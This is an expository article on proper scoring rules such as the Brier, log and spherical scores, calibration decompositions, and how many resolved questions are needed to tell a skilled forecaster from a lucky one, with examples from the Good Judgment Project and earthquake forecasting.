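# Telling forecasting skill from luck: proper scoring rules, sample sizes and waiting times

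## What a forecast score measures and why one result says little

A forecast score measures how closely a stated probability matched what later happened. Meteorologists devised the first scores for weather forecasts. Economists and psychologists later used them to get people to report what they really believe, and intelligence agencies and public websites now use them to rank forecasters on wars, elections and oil prices. But any single score depends heavily on chance. A careful forecaster can do badly on a question that a reckless one gets right, so comparing two forecasters requires estimating how much of the gap between their scores could be due to luck.

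A forecasting question is a precisely worded question about a future event. Unless stated otherwise, the answer is yes or no, and the forecaster gives a probability that it will be yes. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a question from a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, which asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. A question's resolution is the moment when its outcome is settled and forecasts on it can be scored. For this question, that was the first such death, or the end of 2013 if nobody died.

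Giving a forecast a number and a deadline removes two problems with ordinary predictions. The first is that vague predictions are hard to prove wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, and that forecasters in trouble can always claim that the event almost happened or will still happen. The second is that vague words mislead people who are trying to understand each other. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chances of success at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy allegedly took this to mean that success was more likely than that, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

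In a forecasting tournament, many people, teams or algorithms answer the same set of questions and are ranked by their scores. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, a tournament's leaderboard appears once a single question has resolved. This section explains why a ranking at that stage is almost no evidence of skill.

### Scores that reward honesty

The simplest score is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gives "yes" an 80% chance scores 0.8 if the answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no, so higher scores are better.

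Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% earns 0.7 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 0.3, an average of 0.58. Reporting 100% earns 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.70, so the forecaster does better by overstating their certainty. The same happens with more than two outcomes. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a weather forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, and who expects 0.54 from reporting those beliefs but 0.70 from reporting a 100% chance of sun. For unlikely events, the rule rewards reporting a probability that is too low. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a fair die, where forecasting a 5% chance of a six earns more on average than forecasting the real chance of about 17%. The review *Forecasting* (2020) lists the rule among improper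 scores that people still commonly use.

Two other scores avoid this problem. Here q is the forecast probability and x is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Brier score = (q − x)²

Log score = −ln(q) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − q) if it does not

The Brier score and the log score are both penalties, so lower is better and a perfect forecast scores 0. The worst possible Brier score is 1. The log score has no upper limit, since a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. The table shows the average penalty a forecaster should expect from reporting different probabilities for an event they believe has a 70% chance of happening.

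| Report | Probability given to what happened (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | infinite |

Under the first rule the expected reward keeps climbing all the way to 100%. Under the other two the best report is 70%, and a little algebra shows that this does not depend on the number chosen. If the forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected Brier score is

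p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p. For the log score, the expected penalty is −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is also zero only at q = p.

A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. In the definition that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give, a rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The distinction excludes some useless cases. A rule that gives everybody zero whatever they say is proper, because lying gains nothing, but it is not strictly proper. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. (Some writers, Neyman among them, use "proper" for the strict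 kind alone.)

The algebra that shows proper scores reward honesty also shows that they reward accuracy, which matters more to a reader judging forecasters. Neyman notes that a forecaster who believes p but reports q expects to lose the same amount that someone who sincerely believes q loses on average when the right probability is p. For the Brier score that amount is (q − p)², the squared error in the probability. So on average, over many questions, a strictly proper score favours the forecaster whose probabilities are closer to the right ones, as that score measures closeness.

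### One event, two forecasters

The words "on average" matter here. Suppose the best probability anyone could give for an event is 70%. Anna says 70% and Ben says 90%, so Anna is the better forecaster on this question. The event then either happens or does not.

| | Anna, Brier | Ben, Brier | Anna, log | Ben, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Event does not happen | 0.49 | 0.81 | 1.20 | 2.30 |
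| Average, at a 70% chance | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The event happens seven times in ten, and when it does, Ben wins under both scores. Someone who saw only this question would pick the wrong forecaster 70% of the time, much more often than by tossing a coin. Anna scores better on average because Ben's penalty is much larger than hers when the event does not happen. On the Brier score, she loses by 0.08 when it happens and wins by 0.32 when it does not, for an average lead of 0.04. Over three separate questions like this one, Ben would still finish ahead about 34% of the time, whenever all three events happened.

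One can split the score to see where the trouble lies. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, sets out an identity for the Brier score on a single event, which in the lower-is-better form reads

(q − x)² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + (1 − 2q)(x − p)

Here p is the true probability. The first term measures how uncertain the event was and is the same for everyone who answers the question. The second is the penalty for error, which stays small over many questions for a skilled forecaster, whose probabilities tend to lie close to the best obtainable ones. The last term is luck, which is the only term that contains the outcome and averages out to zero.

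Ben's penalty for error is 0.04. His luck term is −0.24 if the event happens and +0.56 if it does not, which is six or fourteen times the size of the penalty we want to measure. Anna has no penalty for error, but her luck term is still −0.12 or +0.28. Only a 50% forecast is free of luck, because it scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, but a person who always forecasts 50% provides no information.

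This split is useful for thinking about scores, but nobody can calculate it for a real record, because the true probability stays unknown even after the event. A single outcome doesn't show whether a 70% forecast was right. Averaging over many questions helps, because the luck terms tend to cancel while the penalties for error do not. The cancelling is slow, and MacKay puts the number of questions needed in the hundreds for a forecaster who is ten percentage points off.

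### Where the scores came from

The Brier score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Meteorologists had argued for half a century about how to grade forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier complained that existing schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because analysing the scoring was often easier than analysing the weather. He tried to describe a scheme that could not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. Colleagues at the Bureau had been testing it on rain forecasts and had some objections. Brier attributed these partly to misunderstanding and partly to the forecasters' disillusionment at learning how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence.

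The log score followed in Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992). The paper, which grew out of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, proposed a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and linked it to the then new theory of information. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of properness to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp.

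Published Brier scores use two different scales, so readers need to check which one applies. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it counts the error in a rain forecast twice, once for rain and once for no rain, and scores run from 0 to 2. In Brier's worked example, ten rain forecasts score 0.19, while forecasting 30% every time would score 0.42 (it rained on three of the ten occasions). On the 0 to 1 scale used here, those scores are 0.095 and 0.21. Both versions are still in use, and even specialists mix them up. For example, Mellers and colleagues score a forecast that Bashar al-Assad had a 60% chance of remaining Syria's president. They write out the two-term sum for the case in which he stays and give the answer as 0.16, but the sum is 0.32, and 0.16 is the score on the 0 to 1 scale.

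Scoring rules also differ in whether a higher or lower score is better. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that an influential 2007 review made higher scores better, while most later work treats scores as penalties, so lower is better. Metaculus uses the log score without the minus sign, which makes higher better. For one of its published scores, it also rescales the result so that a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. On that scale, a 90% forecast scores 85 if the event happens and −232 if it does not. These choices don't change which forecaster does better on a given question, but a score of 0.2 can be respectable or excellent depending on the scale.

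### The Good Judgment Project and the problem of waiting

Much of the evidence about human forecasters comes from one series of four yearly tournaments that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, ran between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on world events, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won each year. Mellers and colleagues report that it gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events, from pandemics to changes of national leader. IARPA averaged Brier scores over days as well as questions, because forecasters could revise their probabilities while a question was open. The project randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions, which let it test whether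 training or teamwork improved accuracy. At the end of each year, it moved its top 2%, the "superforecasters", into elite teams.

The million forecasts provide less evidence for telling skill from luck than their number suggests, because luck enters through the outcomes and there were only about 500 of those. A forecaster who revises a probability every day for six months produces about 180 daily scores on a question, all of which depend on the same yes-or-no outcome. A thousand people who answer the same question also share that one outcome. More forecasts on the same events show in finer detail where people disagree, but they do little to show whose disagreement was justified.

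How long a forecaster must wait for outcomes depends on the subject. The Weather Bureau's trial forecasts covered periods of six hours, so a forecaster who issued one for every period could have collected a hundred outcomes in 25 days. The IARPA questions generally concerned events more than a month and less than a year away, according to AI Impacts, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, which excluded those too easy to distinguish one forecaster from another. Even with an intelligence agency paying for a steady supply of questions, it took four years to reach 500. A volunteer who answered only a fraction of them would have had a far shorter record. For some subjects the wait is longer than a career. Neyman mentions the question of how much the Earth will warm over the 21st century, which cannot be scored until the century ends.

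## Choosing a scoring rule: how the Brier, log and spherical scores separate forecasters

Because outcomes arrive slowly, a score should extract as much evidence as possible from each one. The Brier and log scores are two of infinitely many strictly proper scoring rules, which differ in how heavily they penalize a given error. The Brier score penalizes an error of four percentage points equally at every probability, while the log score penalizes it much more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Over a few dozen questions, this difference can change which forecaster ranks first.

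### Every proper score comes from a curve

In 1971 the mathematician Leonard Savage described a construction that yields every proper score. For a yes-or-no question, start with a curve F(p), drawn over the probabilities from 0 to 1, that is convex, meaning that it bends upwards like a hanging chain. When a forecaster reports q, draw the straight line that just touches the curve at q. The penalty is the vertical gap between the curve and this line, measured at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it does not:

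penalty = F(x) − F(q) − F′(q)(x − q)

Here x is the outcome and F′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. Different curves give different scores.

| Score | Curve F(p) | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | p² − p | (1 − q)² | q² |
| Log | p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | −ln(q) | −ln(1 − q) |
| Spherical | √(p² + (1 − p)²) | 1 − q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) | 1 − (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) |

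The spherical score comes from psychology. It treats the forecast as an arrow with coordinates q and 1 − q, rescales the arrow to length 1, and takes the coordinate for the outcome that happened. The penalty is 1 minus that coordinate, so a 70% forecast receives a penalty of 0.08 if the event happens and 0.61 if it does not.

Neyman explains geometrically why the construction rewards honesty. If the true probability is p, a forecaster's average penalty depends only on how high their line is at p, and a higher line means a smaller penalty. Because the curve is convex, the line for an honest report touches it at p, while the line for any other report passes below it there. An honest report therefore has the smallest average penalty, and reporting q instead increases that penalty by the gap at p between the curve and the line for q.

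The argument also works in reverse. For any fixed report, the expected penalty plotted against the true probability is a straight line. Under a proper score, reporting the true probability always gives the lowest expected penalty, so an honest forecaster's expected penalty follows the lower edge of these lines. The lower edge of a set of straight lines is always concave, so flipping it upside down gives Savage's convex curve.

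### What an error costs

The Brier score splits into an unavoidable part, a penalty for error and luck, and the same split works for every proper score. Adding and subtracting F(p) in Savage's formula, and writing x − q as (x − p) + (p − q), gives

score = −F(p) + [F(p) − F(q) − F′(q)(p − q)] − F′(q)(x − p)

This assumes that the curve is zero at both ends, as it is for the Brier and log scores. The spherical curve equals 1 at both ends, which adds 1 to the score. The term −F(p) is the best possible expected score, the expression in square brackets is the penalty for error, and the last term is luck. MacKay calls F′(q), the multiplier in the luck term, the forecaster's "exposure" to the outcome.

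For a small error, the penalty is approximately ½F″(p)(q − p)², where F″(p) measures how sharply the curve F bends at p. It equals 2 for the Brier score, 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score and 1/(p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2) for the spherical score.

| True probability | Brier curvature | Log curvature | Spherical curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 2 | 11 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 2 | 101 | 1.0 |

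Curvatures can be compared only within a column, because doubling every score would double the curvature without changing any ranking. As the probability falls from 50% to 1%, the penalty for a small error stays the same under the Brier score, rises 25-fold under the log score and falls by almost two thirds under the spherical score.

Suppose one forecaster says 5% when the true probability is 1%, and another says 54% when it is 50%. Both are four percentage points too high. These are their exact expected penalties for error:

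| Error | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 5%, truth 1% | 0.0016 | 0.025 | 0.0009 |
| Says 54%, truth 50% | 0.0016 | 0.003 | 0.0023 |

The log score penalizes a forecast of 5% for a 1% risk nearly eight times as much as a forecast of 54% for a 50% risk. (The ratio would be 25 if four points were a small error at 1%, but the curvature of the log score falls quickly as the probability rises from there.) An insurer who made the first mistake would charge five times the fair price, while the second would hardly matter, so the log score measures the damage better for that purpose. For someone betting small, equal sums at even odds, neither mistake may matter much.

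*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the contrast between the Brier and log scores as one between absolute and relative error. Under the Brier score, if the true probability is below 50%, a forecast of 0% does better on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability. For an event with a 1% chance, a forecast of 0% therefore beats one of 3% on average. Under the log score, the 0% forecast has an infinite expected penalty.

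### Which score gets the most from each question

A scoring rule that penalizes errors more heavily may also increase the effect of luck on scores, so it isn't necessarily more informative. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) proposes comparing proper scores more fairly, by how many past forecasts and outcomes each needs to have a given chance of identifying a perfect forecaster.

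Suppose Anna reports the true probability p and Ben reports p + e, where e is small. On average Ben scores worse by about ½F″(p)e², which is the signal. The luck in the gap between their scores comes from the difference between their exposures, which is about F″(p)e. Multiplying this by x − p gives a quantity with a standard deviation of F″(p)|e|√(p(1 − p)), which is the noise. Therefore

signal ÷ noise = |e| / (2√(p(1 − p)))

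For a small error on a single question, every proper score has the same ratio of signal to noise, because the score's curvature multiplies both and cancels. An error of one percentage point gives a ratio of 0.01 when the true probability is 50% and about 0.05 when it is 1%.

The choice of rule starts to matter when we add up scores across questions, because the rule's curvature sets each question's weight. To get the best ratio of signal to noise in the total, we weight each question by its signal divided by the square of its noise, both measured before weighting. This weight is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is the log score's curvature. The Brier score gives too little weight to questions with probabilities near 0% or 100%, where luck adds little noise, and the spherical score gives them even less.

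For example, take 100 questions with a true probability of 50% and 100 with a true probability of 5%, all independent, and suppose Ben's forecasts are all two percentage points too high. Anna's expected lead is 0.48 standard deviations under the log score, 0.37 under the Brier score and 0.28 under the spherical score. The lead in standard deviations grows with the square root of the number of questions, so the Brier score would need about 70% more questions to match the log score. The log score's advantage shrinks when the true probabilities are closer to 50%. Between 10% and 90%, the range that IARPA's organisers aimed for, its weights vary by less than a factor of three.

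### The log score as a test of two hypotheses

There is a deeper reason for the log score's advantage. Add up the log penalties that two forecasters receive on a set of independent questions, and subtract A's total from B's. Since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers inside them, the result is

ln(probability of all the outcomes according to A ÷ probability of all the outcomes according to B)

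Statisticians call the difference between two forecasters' total log penalties a log likelihood ratio. Suppose Anna said 70% and Ben said 90% on each of four questions, and three of the events happened. Anna's total log penalty is 2.27 and Ben's is 2.62. The difference before rounding is about 0.34, and e^0.34 is about 1.4, so the outcomes were 1.4 times as probable under Anna's forecasts as under Ben's, which is very weak evidence in her favor. A lead of 3 would correspond to a ratio of about 20.

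*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) connects this to the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Suppose we test "A's probabilities are true" against "B's probabilities are true", and fix the chance of rejecting A's probabilities when they are true. By the lemma, no test with that error rate is more likely to detect that B's probabilities are true than one that rejects A's when the likelihood ratio passes a cut-off. A test based on the total difference in log scores does this, so no other score can do better in this setting.

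The guarantee may not hold for the usual question of which of two forecasters is better, because neither is exactly right and "A is at least as good as B" is compatible with many different sets of true probabilities. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) points out that the lemma applies only if the test's false rejection rate exactly equals the chosen rate under the hypothesis being tested. The lemma also requires the questions to be independent. Without these conditions, the log score may still work well, but the lemma no longer shows that it is the best choice.

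Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data. In an earthquake example from Serafini and colleagues, the Brier score ranks a forecast of one thousandth of the true probability above a forecast of four times the true probability, and the log score ranks them the other way round. If the true probability is 1%, these forecasts are 0.001% and 4%. The rankings differ because the two scores measure closeness to the true probability in different ways. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) concludes that a definitive ranking of imperfect forecasters needs some further measure of quality.

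The other problem is forecasts of 0% and 100%. If A says 0% and the event happens, the likelihood ratio rules out A's probabilities for good. This is correct as a test of whether those probabilities were all true, but harsh as a measure of skill, since one careless answer outweighs any number of good ones. *The problem with the Brier score* defends the harshness, arguing that nobody can ever be completely certain. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, objects that if one or two terrible predictions can dominate an average, it may take many more predictions to assess a forecaster accurately. When MacKay's mathematics department switched its football tournaments to the log score, some players bet everything on one result near the end and finished with an infinite penalty. A simple remedy is to forbid 0% and 100%, but the limit chosen, say 1% or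 0.1%, then determines the largest penalty for a single mistake.

### How much the choice changes rankings

The choice among the popular scoring rules can change how forecasters rank, though researchers long thought it made little practical difference. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers used several rules to rank ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events on a public website. The correlation between the Brier and log rankings was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. The person in third place under the Brier score came last under the log score because they tended to give extreme forecasts, some of which were wrong.

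The correlation comes from a very small sample, and leaving out that one person raises it to 0.38. With only 21 outcomes, each ranking also contains a lot of luck, which the two rules weight differently. The result shows how much rankings from a short record can depend on the scoring rule, but not that the Brier and log scores usually disagree this much.

Merkle and Steyvers also compared 624 people, who had each answered at least eight questions, with the average forecast on the same questions. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them, or 83%. The proportion stayed just above 80% for a range of rules that treat "yes" and "no" symmetrically, including the log score. Under a strictly proper rule that mainly penalizes low forecasts for events that then happen, the average beat only 333 people, or 53%. In these questions "yes" meant a change, such as a new conflict or a leader's fall.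 The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change, but this rule penalized it heavily when something did.

Merkle and Steyvers do not recommend that lopsided rule, which gives almost the same score to every forecast between 70% and 100%. They advise deciding first how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed event, then picking a rule that reflects this. Once they had fixed how much worse one error was than the other, the choice among the remaining rules usually made little difference, unless the gap was extreme.

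In some cases the choice of scoring rule does not affect the long-run ranking. If one forecaster has all the information that another has and more, and both use it correctly, the better-informed one does at least as well under every proper score. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) extends this to forecasters with different information. Forecasters are perfectly calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If both are, the one whose forecasts are more spread out, in a precise mathematical sense, scores better under every proper rule. It is therefore useful to know how much of a forecaster's score comes from poor calibration.

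### Calibration and discrimination

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to get this from a record of Brier scores. Unlike the split into penalty and luck, Murphy's decomposition needs no knowledge of the true probabilities. Group together the questions that received the same forecast, and compare each group's forecast with how often its events happened. Then

average Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

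Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the proportion of all the events that happened. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its observed frequency. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and f, so it is large when the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones. Both averages count each group in proportion to its number of questions. (Murphy's own names for miscalibration and discrimination were "reliability" and "resolution", which have other meanings in forecasting.)

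Here is a record of 40 questions, on which 16 of the events happened.

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Added to miscalibration | Added to discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.0050 | 0.0200 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.0100 | 0.0225 |
| All | 40 | 16 | 40% | 0.0150 | 0.0450 |

Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.24 + 0.015 − 0.045 = 0.21. Someone who said 40% every time would have scored 0.24. This forecaster looks overconfident, and would have scored 0.195 by saying 20%, 50% and 70% instead. Correcting the numbers can't improve discrimination, which would take better judgement about which events belong in which group.

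The overconfidence may also be mostly chance. A perfectly calibrated person who made the same forecasts would still show a miscalibration of about 0.011 on average, because observed frequencies in groups of 10 or 20 questions differ by chance from the true probabilities. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, list this bias among the method's limitations. Another is that the analyst must first round the forecasts into groups, because forecasters use many different probabilities.

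The overall frequency f has a clear meaning for daily rain forecasts, but in a tournament that mixes elections, epidemics and share prices, it depends on how the organisers happened to word each question. Asking whether a president will leave office instead of whether the president will stay turns a "yes" into a "no", which leaves the Brier score the same but can change all three of its components. Merkle and Hartman address this by averaging the components over many ways of labelling the outcomes.

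### Scores that stop being proper

A proper score stays proper if an organiser multiplies it by a positive constant or adds something that does not depend on the forecast. Most other adjustments change which report earns the best expected score, so it is easy to make a score improper by accident.

Seismologists ran into this with the parimutuel gambling score, which they used to rank earthquake models. In each region, every model "bets" its probabilities and the models share out the stakes, so one model's score depends on what the others said. If a model gives a probability q and the average of all the models is m, the model receives q/m − 1 if an earthquake happens and (1 − q)/(1 − m) − 1 if none does, and higher is better. Serafini and colleagues show that when the true probability is p, the expected score is

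(q − m)(p − m) / (m(1 − m))

If the average forecast is too high, a model scores better the further its forecast is below that average, even if it is also below the true probability. Suppose the true probability is 10% and a large field of models averages 20%. A model that forecasts 10% scores 0.0625 on average, while one that forecasts 0% scores 0.125. The score is proper only when exactly two models compete directly.

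Serafini and colleagues tested how much this matters by considering 10,000 regions, each with a true earthquake probability of 0.1%. One model gave the right probability and a rival gave a third of it. They declared a winner only if a confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero. For the gambling score, they compared each model with a reference model whose probabilities were five times too high. Some published rankings had also compared models with a reference.

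| Score | Chooses the right model | Chooses the wrong model | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 21% | 0.05% | 79% |
| Log | 30% | 0.05% | 70% |
| Gambling, against a reference | 0% | 33% | 67% |

The gambling score never selects the right model. Both proper scores are usually inconclusive, because 10,000 regions produce only about ten earthquakes, but they almost never select the wrong model.

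A more recent case involved a change of scale. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters, used to report Brier scores, and many readers found them hard to interpret. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index to solve this:

Brier Index = (1 − √average Brier score) × 100%

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. At the time, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the best AI systems 0.103, equivalent to index values of 70.6% and 67.9%. The original post said the index was strictly proper because it always rises when the Brier score falls. Two readers pointed out that strict propriety does not follow from this, and a correction in March 2026 withdrew the claim.

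Forecasters don't know the outcomes in advance, so they would maximise the expected index. Because the index uses the square root of the Brier score, the forecasts that do this can differ from those that minimise the expected Brier score. On one question, the square root of the Brier score is the distance between forecast and outcome, so the index is the probability given to what happened, which rewards exaggeration. If each event has a 70% chance and the questions are independent, the forecast that maximises the expected index is 100% for one or two questions, about 87% for three and about 72% for ten. With the hundreds of questions that ForecastBench uses, the distortion is tiny.

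The correction also left the leaderboard unchanged, because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, which preserves their order. Taking the root on each question and then averaging would have produced an improper linear score and a different ranking. In a simulation with five forecasters in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026), the log score ranked the ideal forecaster first, but such a linear score favoured a biased pessimist.

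Rewards that are nonlinear in the score, like nonlinear formulas, can weaken a proper scoring rule's incentive to forecast honestly. Bonuses for beating a threshold and prizes that go only to the winner are both nonlinear. MacKay advises making any bonus proportional to the score itself.

### What speaks for each rule

The Brier score suits most general comparisons of forecasters on questions that are not too lopsided. The penalty for one answer never exceeds 1, even for a forecast of 0% or 100%, and Murphy's decomposition is simple to calculate. Greenberg mentions that the economist Reinhard Selten justified the score by its symmetry, meaning that A's expected lead over B if A's probabilities are right equals B's expected lead over A if B's are right. Its main weakness is that it barely distinguishes a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. It can also give odd results when there are more than two possible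 outcomes. In MacKay's example of a football match that Brazil wins, a forecast of 50% win, 30% draw and 20% loss scores better than one of 55%, 45% and 0%, although the second gave a Brazil win a higher probability.

For rare events, or when resolved questions are scarce and their probabilities vary widely, the case for the log score is stronger. It weights questions efficiently and depends only on the probability given to what happened. It also has a direct meaning in money, because when a gambler bets optimally against a bookmaker's odds, the gap between the gambler's and the bookmaker's log scores is the logarithm of the factor by which the gambler's money has grown. Serafini and colleagues suggest it for alarm systems, where overconfidence could lead to deaths. Anyone using it should set a rule for extreme forecasts before the first question opens, and check whether one or two answers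 account for the final gap between forecasters.

The spherical score has a narrower use. Like the Brier score, it has an upper limit, but it puts more weight on the middle of the range, so MacKay suggests it for finely balanced situations such as detecting slightly biased coins. It gives the least weight to questions near 0% and 100%, where small errors are easiest to detect. Few forecasting sites publish it, so it is hard to compare with other results.

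A judge should choose the scoring rule before seeing any results. Merkle and Steyvers observe that proper scores encourage forecasters to be honest but do much less to constrain the person who picks the score. Someone who tries several rules after the outcomes are known can often find one under which their preferred forecaster wins.

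## How many resolved questions are needed to tell two forecasters apart

Even after fixing the scoring rule in advance, a judge must decide how large a lead is convincing. If one forecaster's probabilities are typically off by 15 percentage points and another's by 10, the judge needs about 1,100 independent questions to have a good chance of identifying the better one. This estimate is calculated using the Brier score and the normal distribution.

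### Against a forecaster who is always right

Suppose again that Anna always reports the true probability p and Ben reports p + e. Under the Brier score, Anna's lead on each question has an expected value of e² and a standard deviation of 2e√(p(1 − p)). Over n independent questions, her average lead has the same expected value, but its standard deviation shrinks to 2e√(p(1 − p))/√n.

MacKay considers a 10-point error on events with a 50% chance. Anna's expected lead is 0.01, but her lead on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 questions, the standard deviation of her average lead is 0.01, equal to the expected lead, and Ben finishes ahead about 16% of the time. After 400 questions it is 0.005, and Ben finishes ahead about 2% of the time.

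Small errors are hard to detect because Anna's expected lead shrinks with the square of Ben's error, while the random variation in that lead shrinks only in proportion to the error. If Ben's error halves, her expected lead falls to a quarter but the variation only halves, so it takes four times as many questions to give the same confidence.

### How large a lead is convincing

Anna will usually finish ahead of Ben well before her lead is large enough to persuade somebody who doesn't know which of them is better. The usual statistical standard guards against two mistakes. One is declaring a winner when the forecasters are equally good. To make this mistake no more than 5% of the time, a judge should ignore any lead, in either direction, of less than 1.96 standard deviations. The other mistake is missing a real difference. For an 80% chance of detecting it, which statisticians call 80% power,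 the expected lead must be another 0.84 standard deviations beyond that threshold, or 2.8 in total. Setting e² equal to 2.8 standard deviations and solving for n gives

n = 7.84 × 4p(1 − p) / e²

where 7.84 is 2.8 squared. The table gives the number of independent questions that this formula requires.

| Ben's error | True probability 50% | True probability 30% or 70% | True probability 10% or 90% |
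|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 200 | 160 | 70 |
| 10 points | 780 | 660 | 280 |
| 5 points | 3,100 | 2,600 | 1,100 |
| 2 points | 19,600 | 16,500 | 7,100 |

A test with too few questions can miss real differences, and it also tends to overstate the ones it detects. After 100 questions at 50%, Anna's expected lead over a Ben who is 10 points off is 0.01, but she needs a lead of about 0.02 to pass the test, which she has a 17% chance of getting. If she passes, her measured lead is at least about twice the true lead, so the short records that look most convincing are also the ones that overstate the lead most.

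The formula is less reliable for rare events because it assumes that the average lead follows a normal distribution. If Ben says 5% when the truth is 1%, the formula gives a sample size of only 194 questions. On average, about two events happen in that many questions, so the result depends on a few outcomes. Ben finishes ahead if six or more events happen. The exact chance of that is 1.4%, but the normal distribution gives 0.3%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against relying on the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

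### Two imperfect forecasters

In practice, both forecasters make errors. Let a be the root-mean-square of Ben's errors (the square root of the average squared error) and b the same measure for Anna. Anna is better, so a is larger than b, and her expected lead is a² − b².

Luck now depends on the gap between the two forecasts. If Ben and Anna give the same probability, they get the same score whatever happens. If they differ by g, the luck in the difference has a standard deviation of 2g√(p(1 − p)). When their errors are independent and average zero, the average of g² is a² + b², so

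n = 7.84 × 4p(1 − p) × (a² + b²) / (a² − b²)²

The factor 4p(1 − p) is 1 for a 50% event and averages 0.67 when the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Using that average, errors of 15 and 10 points give the figure of about 1,100 questions. Against a forecaster who was always right, Ben's 15-point errors would show up after about 230. Anna's own errors cut her expected lead from 0.0225 to 0.0125 and add noise to the comparison. (The formula ignores a further source of noise, the variation in the size of the errors from question to question, which adds about 6% here if the errors are normally distributed.)

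The next table applies the formula to several pairs, again with 4p(1 − p) averaging 0.67 and with independent questions.

| Typical errors, worse and better forecaster | Expected lead (Brier) | Worse one ahead after 50 questions | Worse one ahead after 200 questions | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 points | 0.040 | 4% | under 0.1% | 130 |
| 20 and 10 points | 0.030 | 12% | 1% | 290 |
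| 10 and 0 points | 0.010 | 19% | 4% | 530 |
| 15 and 10 points | 0.0125 | 27% | 12% | 1,100 |
| 10 and 5 points | 0.0075 | 28% | 12% | 1,200 |
| 12 and 10 points | 0.0044 | 40% | 31% | 6,600 |

The middle columns also help a judge who has to choose a forecaster now. Suppose the judge knows that one of two forecasters is typically off by 15 points and the other by 10, but not which is which. After 50 questions, the one with the better score has a 73% chance of being the better forecaster. That is useful if the choice is easy to reverse, though it falls well short of the usual standard of proof.

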